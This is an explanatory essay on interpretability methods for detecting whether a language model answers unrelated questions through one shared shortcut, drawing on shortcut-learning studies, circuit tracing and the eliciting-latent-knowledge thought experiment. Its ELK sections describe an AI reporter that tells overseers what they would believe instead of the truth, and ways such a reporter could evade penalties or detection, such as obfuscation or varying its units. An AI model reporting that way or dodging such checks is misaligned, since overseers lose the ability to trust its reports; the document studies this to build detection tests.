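# Whether a model uses the same internal features to answer unrelated questions

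## Right answers reached in different ways

Two large language models can score equally well on a set of questions but produce their answers by different internal processes. One may work out each answer from the relevant facts, while the other relies on a pattern in how people write questions. Interpretability researchers have methods for attributing an answer to particular parts of a network. They could try to tell the two models apart by applying these methods to many unrelated questions and checking whether the same parts keep turning up.

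### Answering from the sentence pattern

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) from MIT, Northeastern University and Meta produced models that rely on such a regularity. They took three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, and trained them further on 21,606 short statements, each linking a subject to an object, such as a place to its country or a book to its author. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Statements about countries used the wording "… is generally understood to have a fundamental association with …". The researchers made the wording vague so that nothing in its meaning would point to countries.

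The researchers then altered prompts such as "Where is Paris located?" in several ways. The version "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" keeps both the pattern and the meaning. "Where is Paris undefined?" keeps the pattern but breaks the meaning, and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" keeps the pattern but fills it with random words. "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" keeps the meaning but changes the pattern. A model that relies on meaning has no basis for answering "France" to the second or third version. The researchers also put places and their countries into sentence patterns that the training data had used only for other subjects, such as genre.

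The table shows the share of correct completions for the instruction-following versions of OLMo-2. The first figure in each cell is for wording that matches the kind of fact, and the second is for wording borrowed from another kind of fact.

| Prompt wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
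| Opposite meanings | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Swapping in words of opposite meaning made almost no difference to the score, while borrowing another pattern roughly halved it. An MIT News article by Adam Zewe reports that models often still answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense, but in the study they did so only 13% to 24% of the time, so the clouded Paris example is striking but not typical.

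The design also limits what can be concluded from the high scores. Because the wording was so vague, the pattern and its stock words were nearly the only sign of which fact to give. Some of the "opposite" prompts also reverse the meaning twice, since to "lack a superficial detachment" is not far from having an association. The experiment establishes that a model can learn to answer from a pattern, but how far ordinary models do so is less clear. When Shaib and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mood of short messages, with the instructions reworded in synonyms, it scored 0.69 in some patterns and 0.36 in others. But they had sorted the patterns by whether the model already answered correctly in them, which makes a gap more likely, and they could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data. Llama-4-Maverick's scores barely differed between patterns, which they took as a sign that it reached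 right answers in another way, by memorising pairs.

### Shortcuts, and why accuracy misses them

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on familiar data without doing what the question asks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Location, shape and pixel count all give the right answers on pictures like these, so a network's score on them can't show which rule it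 has learned.

What counts as the intended rule depends on what people wanted from the task, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. So anyone who calls something a shortcut should first write down what the question was supposed to require.

For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the requirement is easy to write down: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Working out an answer from the facts and operations that this question needs is *question-specific computation*. A *shared shortcut* is one shortcut that a model uses for many questions that otherwise have nothing in common. Multiple-choice tests offer an obvious opening for one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, draws on earlier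 findings that language models beat chance when they see only the options and never the question. A rule such as "pick the odd one out" would work equally well in chemistry and in history. (Beating chance this way is not always a cheat. Sometimes a model can guess from the options what the question must have been, and then answer it properly.)

The sentence-pattern models may have had a shared shortcut in this sense, with one internal mechanism that recognised patterns of every kind and chose the type of answer, or they may have had many small shortcuts, each linking one pattern to its own kind of answer. Shaib and colleagues measured only outputs, and it is impossible to tell from outputs alone which the models had.

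Models that score almost the same on one test can score very differently on another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the training examples. On familiar test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence uses the same words as the first but does not follow from it. A model that answers yes whenever the words match would get every such pair wrong. The copies scored between 0% and 66% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

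Testing on unfamiliar data exposed the difference there because the researchers knew which rule to look for. It is less reliable without that knowledge. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models by accuracy on five outside datasets, and by how much accuracy dropped on questions where known shortcuts fail. For one popular dataset, NaturalQuestions, the two rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.70 for familiar test data). This is partly because outside datasets can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA, two of the outside datasets, lost about five times as much accuracy on questions where the shortcuts fail as a model trained on the original data.

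Even a complete record of a network's outputs doesn't show how the network produces them, which is why researchers need to look inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two tiny networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one found by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other produced by standard training. The evolved network kept different aspects of the picture largely separate, while the trained one scattered and mixed them, a difference nobody could have detected from the picture alone. A network that draws a single picture is very different from a language model, and a messy network doesn't necessarily use a shortcut.

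### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that interpretability researchers still use. Each token position has a *residual stream*, the running total of the token's original numbers and everything the layers have added so far. The stream only carries information; each layer reads from it and adds a result back, so later layers can use what earlier ones produced.

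A layer has two parts. The first contains several *attention heads* that run side by side, each of which moves information from one token position to another. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model predicts the next word at the position of "is", so attention heads must bring information about Dallas there. The second part is the *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It consists of *neurons*, each of which computes one number from the residual stream and adds back a fixed pattern scaled by that number.

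*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 heads and MLP blocks and 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

### Features, attribution and circuits

Before crediting an answer to parts of a model, a researcher has to choose a *unit*, the kind of part to credit. Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, since each does many unrelated jobs. Neurons are smaller but have the same problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, known as superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This is a serious problem for a test of sharing, because two questions could depend on the same neuron for entirely different reasons, and the neuron would look like a shared feature.

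This is why researchers are interested in *features*. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular combination of numbers that rise and fall together. It tends to stand for one thing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives past tense, character names and sentiment as examples. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) admit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their notion of a feature remains fuzzy and changes as their tools improve.

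A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, simpler network that finds features without anyone naming them beforehand. Researchers record the model's activity at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, over a very large amount of text. The autoencoder converts each record into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the record from that list. It is trained to rebuild the records accurately with only a few entries in the list active at once. As a result, the entries tend to correspond to things that recur in text, and each entry is treated as a feature. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages in which it is most active. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a total of 425,984 features across 26 layers, of which roughly 100 per layer are active at any one token.

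A *transcoder* also produces a long list with few active entries, but it is trained to predict the numbers that come out of an MLP block from the numbers that go in (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, so researchers can trace one feature's influence on another through the block. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, judged by how few features they used, how closely they matched the model and how easily people could interpret the features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released both tools for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, so researchers can study those models without training their own.

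Transcoder features imitate the model imperfectly, though, so a test built on them will miss whatever they leave out. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of a small 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the result predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, excluding the easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

*Attribution* means scoring each unit by how much it contributed to one particular answer. There are several ways to calculate the score, and they do not always agree. The same unit can also score differently for different answers, since a feature for Texas may matter a great deal to one question and not at all to another. A *circuit* is the small set of connected units that a researcher credits with a behaviour, including the connections between them.

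Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence of question-specific computation. But they also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route. A single answer can therefore come from both, and a test needs to measure how much each contributes. This example is also among the roughly one quarter of prompts they tried for which their method gave them satisfying insight.

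### Unrelated questions and the test

Two questions are *unrelated* if answering them requires different facts and different operations. For example, answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires looking up two geographical facts in order, while answering "Seven boxes of six eggs hold how many eggs?" requires multiplication.

A bad pair of questions would be one about chemistry and one about Roman history, each with four lettered options. The facts are unrelated, but both questions require the model to compare options and produce a letter. It would use some of the same features for that even if it answered both by recalling the relevant facts. It might also use the same guessing trick on both. High overlap on such a pair could come from the shared format or the shared trick, and there would be no way to tell which.

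The test should use such questions to show whether the model reaches its right answers to unrelated questions through one common route that does not depend on their content. It has four steps.

1. Choose many unrelated questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Attribute each answer to internal features, and keep the set of features that contributed most to it.
3. Measure the *overlap* between the sets, meaning how far the features behind one answer are also those behind another, and compare it with the overlap in a similar model that is believed not to have the shortcut.
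4. Switch off the features that many of the sets share, and see whether the answers change.

Step 3 includes a comparison because some overlap is normal. Nearly every answer needs *general-purpose machinery*, such as the units that handle grammar, word position and answer format, so even a model without any shortcut will use some of the same units across questions. Step 4 is needed because an attribution score is an estimate, and a feature can score highly on a hundred answers without determining any of them. Researchers have worked on each of these steps separately, but no published study appears to have run all four together on a set of unrelated questions.

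## Why a shared shortcut should show up as overlap, and when it would not

The test depends on an argument about what information a model uses to reach its answers. The argument has three premises.

1. A shared shortcut uses the same information inside the model whatever the question is.
2. Question-specific computation uses different information for unrelated questions.
3. Attribution reveals which information the model used.

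If all three are true, a model with a shared shortcut will show high overlap across unrelated questions, and a model that works out each answer will show low overlap. High overlap is then evidence of a shortcut, but how strong it is depends on how often each kind of model shows it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of models with a shared shortcut showed high overlap and 30% of models without one did too (nobody appears to have measured the real rates). High overlap would then triple the odds that a model had a shortcut, because 0.9 is three times 0.3, and low overlap would cut the odds to a seventh, because 0.1 is a seventh of 0.7. The test would miss more shortcuts if they don't always use the same information, which lowers the 90%, and would give more false positives if question-specific answers share more than expected, which raises the 30%.

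### What internal measurements can reveal

The argument assumes that looking inside a model can reveal differences that are not visible in its outputs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a small example with two networks, one that feeds its signals back in a loop and one that passes them along a chain. Both have exactly the same statistical relationship between input and output, so it is impossible to tell them apart from their outputs. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. A language model is a much harder case, because the researchers in this example knew both candidate mechanisms in advance and only had to choose between them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that internal activity helps distinguish two models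 only if they compute in systematically different ways on at least some inputs.

Attribution is also less direct than a recording, since it explains an answer and several explanations may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many different circuits that each reproduced a small network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit. An attribution method might therefore pick different units for two questions that the model answers in the same way. The test would then find little overlap and miss the shortcut.

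### The vault, the diamond and two ways of reporting

The idea of a shortcut that uses the same information for every question has a precedent in a thought experiment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the equipment in a vault guarding a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, uses the camera's current view and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera would show afterwards. The system then carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But some actions would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look good. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its internal activity to predict such a video correctly.

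To ask the system whether the diamond is still there, people add a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions using the predictor's internal activity. They can train it only on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the right answer, and two quite different reporters would get all of those cases right.

The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's activity that represent the diamond and turns them into an answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when something would fool a person. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a good fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

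So the human simulator is a shared shortcut. It answers many kinds of questions correctly on familiar cases without reporting what happened in the vault. Researchers still use the distinction, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which trains language models under oversight of varying quality.

### Why the simulator needs the whole human model

Christiano and colleagues picture both the predictor and the person as using a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on some of the others. A person's network might have variables for where the diamond is, whether there was a robber and whether the camera works. The person sees only the video and has to find the best explanation for it. What to conclude about the diamond depends on whether the camera works, which depends on whether a robber could have reached it, and so on. A simulator therefore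 has to do "inference in the entire human Bayes net to answer even a single question" before it can read off the variable the question is about. The direct translator can read just the few variables it needs, because the predictor has already worked out their values.

They also write out a version in code, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of moving objects. To answer whether an object is at a certain place and time, the direct translator checks the predictor's cells at that place and time for the object's pattern. The human simulator first computes everything that a person would infer from the totals. This step doesn't take the question as an input, so it is the same for every question about the same scene.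 The simulator uses the question only at the end, to pick out the relevant part of the result.

The argument is weaker for a language model that answers questions about many subjects. In the vault, every question about a scene involves the same video. But what people believe about Roman history has little bearing on what they believe about chemistry, so a simulator could leave out the parts of the human model that a question doesn't need. Two of its answers might then share only general features, such as those for "what people would say".

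Even those features might not stand out. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so an honest model probably also has features for what people would say. Christiano and colleagues discuss the possibility that a reporter reuses the predictor's knowledge of people instead of building its own. If a reference model uses the same features for ordinary purposes, comparing its overlap with the suspect model's may not reveal the shortcut.

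The name "human simulator" can also suggest a system that wants to please people. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) argues that the main problem is a reporter that reasons for itself from the inputs and ignores what the predictor has worked out, whatever its motive. Simulating a person is only one way of doing that. The overlap test fits this view well because it looks for a shared method and needs no theory of what a model wants. But a reporter could reason for itself in a different way for each subject, leaving no shared method to find.

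Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would produce the direct translator, and they do not propose the overlap test, which compares the units behind answers to unrelated questions. Their nearest idea is to examine the reasons a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own picture of the world is consistent, whereas a human simulator's answers are consistent largely because it searches for a story that makes sense. The researchers say this is probably the approach that excites them most, but admit that they can't yet define what a "reason" is.

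### Penalties on the simulator, and how they fail

Since both reporters get every training case right, Christiano and colleagues looked for some other property of the human simulator that training could penalise. They dropped an idea once they could describe one possible case, however unlikely, in which it failed. A diagnostic test doesn't have to meet that standard, because it can be useful even if it sometimes goes wrong. Still, their counterexamples show where the premises behind the overlap test are weak.

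"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers penalising computation time, since running the whole human model seems like more work than looking up an answer. But the human model stays the same size however large the predictor grows. If the predictor had, say, 10 trillion variables, finding and combining the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person. The report describes this counterexample as leaving more hope than the earlier ones, because training questions that require hard enough reasoning might still make simulation slower.

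The overlap test doesn't depend on which reporter is slower. But a predictor like this could cause a false alarm, because if almost every question requires reading a large share of the predictor's variables, the direct translator's answers will overlap heavily too.

Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, so it is suspicious if a reporter relies on it when the predictor has already represented the theft. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation that went into whatever it reads. In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft takes place. A reporter that stops as soon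 as it can compute what people will believe could answer "safe" without reading the video. It would stop at different points in different cases, and so read different variables. Its answers would still reflect people's beliefs instead of the facts, but they might have few units in common, so the overlap test could miss it.

A third idea is to penalise methods of answering that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense in a predictor that arranged its variables differently. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with many predictors, and training could penalise it for that. But it would avoid the penalty if it checked a randomly chosen detail of the predictor before each answer and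 gave a nonsensical answer whenever the detail was wrong. It would have to contain a description of the predictor, but this could be short if the predictor follows simple rules. Since each answer depends on its check, attribution might include the check. Because the checks vary, this would lower the overlap between answers that otherwise come from the same route.

### What the 2022 prize entries add

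In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them.

Several entrants suggested penalising a reporter for depending on too many of the predictor's activations, the individual numbers that make up its internal activity. This is closer to the overlap test, because it concerns which units an answer depends on. If the reporter can select different activations for each case, it may sometimes need fewer to predict what a person will believe than to report what is true, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator. A fixed set for each question fails if the predictor stores facts as a list of sentences in some internal language, with positions that depend on the order in which it came across them, because no small set would reliably contain the answer.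 A random set fails if the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator, because nearly any set large enough for translation would also be large enough for simulation.

If a predictor stores facts in a list, the overlap between two computations could look too high when unrelated facts occupy the same position, or too low when the same fact occupies different positions. Using features instead of neurons helps if the features reflect what a fact is about rather than where it is stored.

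If a simulator needs very few activations, the overlap can look negligible even when the shortcut determines every answer. Suppose the shortcut uses 10 features, and the set behind each answer also contains 90 others that differ from question to question. Any two sets then share 10 of the 190 features that appear in at least one of them, or about 5%.

Other entrants proposed recognising the human simulator by its similarity to a model that predicts human behaviour. The center replied that a simulator could exist in an obfuscated form, which gives the same answers but has a structure too scrambled to recognise or reuse, and that this form could still be simpler than direct translation. The overlap test might still detect an obfuscated simulator, because it only checks whether the same units keep turning up, not what they do. It would miss a simulator that used different units for each question.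 There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce one, but training a model to score low on the overlap test would favour it, so it is safer to use the test only on models that have finished training.

### Two classifiers with identical answers

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, describes a simpler version of the problem, which he calls discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Two classifiers give the same answer to every input in a certain set, but only one reaches its answers in the intended way. The task is to use their internal activity to identify which one, without labelled examples on which they disagree. In the hard form, even unlabelled examples of that kind are unavailable.

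In one of his examples, the good classifier sorts statements by whether they are true, and the bad one by whether smart humans think they are true. An obvious approach is to find the features behind each classifier's answers, read their labels and look for any that don't belong. This worked in the SHIFT experiment by Marks and colleagues, where people could easily spot gender features in a classifier that was meant to identify professions.

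Marks expects this approach to fail for truth. Features are labeled based on the text that activates them. On statements that people can check, a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would activate on the same text, so the features may be as hard to tell apart as the classifiers were.

Some evidence suggests that models keep the truth separate from what a particular person would say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. When asked about its identity, the model answered in character 98.4% of the time. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that separates true from false statements using the model's internal activity. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, false claims that the figures would have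 believed moved only 0.05 towards "true".

This only partly answers Marks's worry. The probe was trained on statements whose truth people already know, so it could be tracking what informed people believe today. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

The overlap test is attractive here because it doesn't need labels. A researcher can count how often a feature recurs without deciding whether it stands for truth or for human opinion. Marks describes a case where this could help. If a classifier uses what the cameras will show to judge whether the diamond is safe, its answers will always depend on features for cameras. He proposes looking for features that are clearly about cameras, but a researcher could notice the same features recurring before knowing what they represent.

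Recurrence can't prove that a feature is illegitimate, because a model that assesses truth might use a single truth feature for statements on every subject. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that many models separate true from false statements in much the same way across a wide range of subjects. In its own experiments, transformers also learned to separate the two when trained on simplified data in which "true" just meant whatever appeared most often with a given subject. A feature that recurs across true-or-false questions could therefore reflect truth, human opinion or frequency, and the overlap would look the same in each case, so these questions are a poor choice for the test.

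### Four ways of answering and the overlap to expect

The three premises contrast a shared shortcut with question-specific computation, but a model can also answer correctly by using many separate shortcuts or by memorising the answers. The table shows how much overlap to expect across unrelated questions in each case.

| How the model answers | Expected overlap | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
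| Works out each answer, with some shared machinery | Moderate, and close to that of a reference model | Taking the shared machinery for a shortcut |
| Uses one shared shortcut | High, and above that of a reference model | Missing the shortcut because its units vary or attribution overlooks them |
| Uses many local shortcuts, each for one kind of question | Low between kinds, high within a kind | Taking low overlap for question-specific computation |
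| Recalls memorised answers | Very low, apart from general-purpose machinery | Taking low overlap for question-specific computation |

When a model works out each answer, a false alarm means the second premise has failed, because the questions use the same information after all. This can happen simply because they have the same answer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) recorded the internal states of several language models and found that the states for questions with the same answer converge on the same region. A country's region, located using questions about people's citizenship, also identified that country in questions about towns and films.

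These regions also affect the models' answers. When a model had answered a question wrongly, Rana moved its state to the region for the right answer. Late in the network, this corrected the answer in 83% to 97% of cases, while moving the state the same distance in a random direction did so in only 2% to 4%. An intervention on what questions in the same region share could therefore change the answers even if the model uses no shortcut, and the result could be mistaken for evidence of one.

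The test can miss a shared shortcut if the first or third premise fails. The shortcut may use different information in different cases, like the reporter that stops early, or attribution may not pick up the units the shortcut uses. Even when both premises hold, the test can miss the shortcut if the reference model has it too. The reference model's overlap will then be just as high, so the suspect model will look normal.

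The test can mislead even when all three premises are true, if the model uses local shortcuts. The sentence-pattern models that Shaib and colleagues trained may have worked this way, in which case questions with different patterns would share few internal features. The premises imply that question-specific computation produces low overlap, but local shortcuts can produce it too, so a low score doesn't rule out shortcuts.

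Memorised answers lead to the same mistake, and Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, provides an exact example. He compares two ways of adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. With five numbers there are 25 possible sums. One model stores a separate entry for each sum, and the other applies a single rule to all of them, yet both give the same answers with the same confidence. For each sum, Lžičař calculates which of the model's adjustable parts would affect the error on that answer, and by how much. In the model with separate entries, no two sums have any of these parts in common. In the model with a single rule, the results are identical for all 25. (This is a calculation about idealised models, not a measurement of features in a trained one.)

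Here the model that adds has complete overlap, while the one that memorised the answers has none. A tester who took high overlap as a sign of cheating would accuse the wrong model. This happens because all 25 questions need the same operation, and it would be much less likely with unrelated questions.

Researchers can't tell from low overlap on unrelated questions whether a model is using memorised answers or local shortcuts rather than question-specific computation. To find out, they have to change a fact that the answer should depend on, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would have kept answering "Austin".

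## Choosing the questions and the models to compare

Two answers can depend on the same units because the questions need the same facts or the same operation, have the same answer, or come in the same format. Each of these raises the overlap even if the model isn't using a shortcut. A good set of questions varies all four independently. If every chemistry question were multiple choice and every history question open-ended, nobody could tell whether low overlap between them came from the subject or the format.

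### Rules for the questions

The simplest way to keep the four apart is to write each question in several formats and spread the answers evenly. Because of the convergence Rana found, a chemistry question and a history question are not fully unrelated if they share an answer, such as "yes" or "B".

The model must answer every question in the set correctly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) similarly traces models only on tasks they perform with reasonable accuracy. Testers should check accuracy separately in each format. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 9.2 percentage points higher in multiple-choice than in open-ended form, although the scoring method changed along with the format. The reference model must also answer the questions correctly, or the two overlap scores will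 be based on different sets of questions.

The questions must also be ones that a shortcut could answer. Otherwise a model that relies on a shortcut elsewhere will look normal. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes finding such questions by removing information that should be essential and checking whether a model can still answer. On one reading task, a model that saw only the question, without the passage, scored 91%, while the best ordinary model scored 93%. The survey also describes contrast sets, in which experts change a passage slightly so that the right answer changes. A model with a shortcut will often get the changed version wrong, so these versions can't be used to measure overlap, but they help to check which models have the shortcut.

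Some pairs of questions should be deliberately related, to test the measure. If it finds little overlap even where a model ought to use the same units, then low overlap on unrelated questions is not evidence that the model uses different units for them.

| Pair | Example | Overlap to expect without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| One question, reworded | "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and "Name the capital of the state that Dallas is in." | Highest |
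| Same operation, different facts | The Dallas question and "What is the capital of the province containing Vancouver?" | Fairly high |
| Unrelated, same format | The Dallas question and "Seven boxes of six eggs hold how many eggs?", both open-ended | Low, plus whatever the format adds |
| Unrelated, different formats | The Dallas question, open-ended, and the egg question with four lettered options | Lowest |

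The evidence for the second row is mixed. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked at attention heads that represent which task a model is doing. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for two styles of prompt. Similar tasks, such as different kinds of fact retrieval, also shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. But *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) found little sharing between tasks that look closely related, such as working with months, weekdays and clock positions. The median *Jaccard index*, which is the number of units two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was only 12% for neurons in one layer. Activity from one task could still partly repair another, so the low figure didn't mean that the tasks had nothing in common.

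A model can use different circuits even for versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four simple tasks and compared 136 pairs of versions. The median overlap between circuits was between 45% and 55%, and each version's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. Rewordings of a single question are therefore the safest check, and pairs that share only a task are a weaker one.

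Rai and colleagues also give a reason to attribute each question separately. When they mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, the usual method returned one circuit that worked well for both. Only 28% of its edges (the connections between units) appeared in both of the circuits they had traced for the individual tasks, and most of the others appeared in only one. Averaging over a mixture can therefore make two mechanisms look like one, which is the mistake to avoid in the overlap test. If a single question gives too noisy a result, averaging over rewordings of that question is safer.

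### Format as the main confound

Format is the hardest of the four to control, because every question has one and the model needs internal mechanisms to process it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of format in language models that grade text. These models can give conflicting verdicts on the same text depending on whether the prompt asks for a number or for yes or no.

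The models compared were two sizes of Gemma-3, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model judged how grammatical a sentence was, how consistent one statement was with another, how similar two sentences were, how helpful a response was, and how positive a review was. Every task came in two formats: a rating from 1 to 5 and a choice of category, usually yes or no.

For each task, the researchers scored the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks and kept those that contributed most. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer edges recovered nearly all of the judgement. The table gives their overlap figures for grammar, consistency and similarity ratings on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The two rows for reworded prompts use the top 200 edges.

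| Circuits compared | Jaccard index for edges |
|---|---|
| Same task, two halves of the data | 65–80% |
| Same task, instruction reworded | 54–75% |
| Same task, instruction reworded and labels renamed | 42–56% |
| Different tasks, both with ratings | 24–49% |
| Random edges | 0.7–5% |

Different tasks share far more edges than expected by chance. Renaming labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence" to "Input", noticeably lowered the overlap. In the worst case (similarity on Qwen2.5-7B, with only 50 edges), it fell to 18%, no higher than for two different tasks.

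Feldhus and colleagues also looked at where in the network the overlap occurred. Tasks with ratings shared more edges than chance from the middle layers onward. The similarity task also shared edges with its own yes-or-no version through the middle layers, but in the final layers it had less in common with that version than with ratings of grammar, consistency or helpfulness. Near the output, tasks that share an answer format can therefore overlap more than tasks that ask the same question.

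The attention heads show the same split. Of 17 heads the researchers analysed for grammar on Gemma-3-12B, three contributed to both formats, nine only to ratings and five only to yes-or-no answers. Similarly, most of the top transcoder features from layer 25 to layer 40 were active on every rating prompt and simply indicated that a number would come next. An overlap test on rating questions would always pick up these features, whether or not the model had a shortcut.

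Feldhus and colleagues call the part that both formats use the *Latent Evaluator*, and they argue that it computes the judgement before other units turn that judgement into a number or a word. To test whether it was specific to judging, they set its units to zero and gave the models knowledge tests. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%, but zeroing the same number of random units lowered it to 20%. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, because its score fell from 79% to 18% with the Latent Evaluator zeroed and only to 56% with random units zeroed.

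This shared trunk may do more than evaluate. The circuits the researchers traced for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge and reasoning, included between 53% and 94% of the trunk's components, compared with about 5% for random sets. The researchers suggest that answering such questions also involves evaluation, but a trunk used this widely could equally be general-purpose. Either way, its presence isn't evidence of a shortcut. The five judging tasks need different facts but a similar operation, so they don't count as unrelated.

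The usual way to keep a shared format from confounding the comparison is to ask the unrelated questions in different formats. This doesn't work if the suspected shortcut needs a particular format, as "pick the odd one out" needs answer options, because changing the format would remove the shortcut too. The tester then has to keep the format fixed and give the same questions to a reference model, which also has to handle that format.

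### Why one model's score means little alone

There is no general scale for judging whether an overlap of 20% is low. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, traced how the small Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a prompt, using common words in some prompts and rare words in others. In the largest model, the circuits for different word frequencies shared only 37% of their edges, even though tests showed that the model was doing the same computation. Repeated tracing with words of similar frequency also gave different circuits, so much of the difference came from the tracing method.

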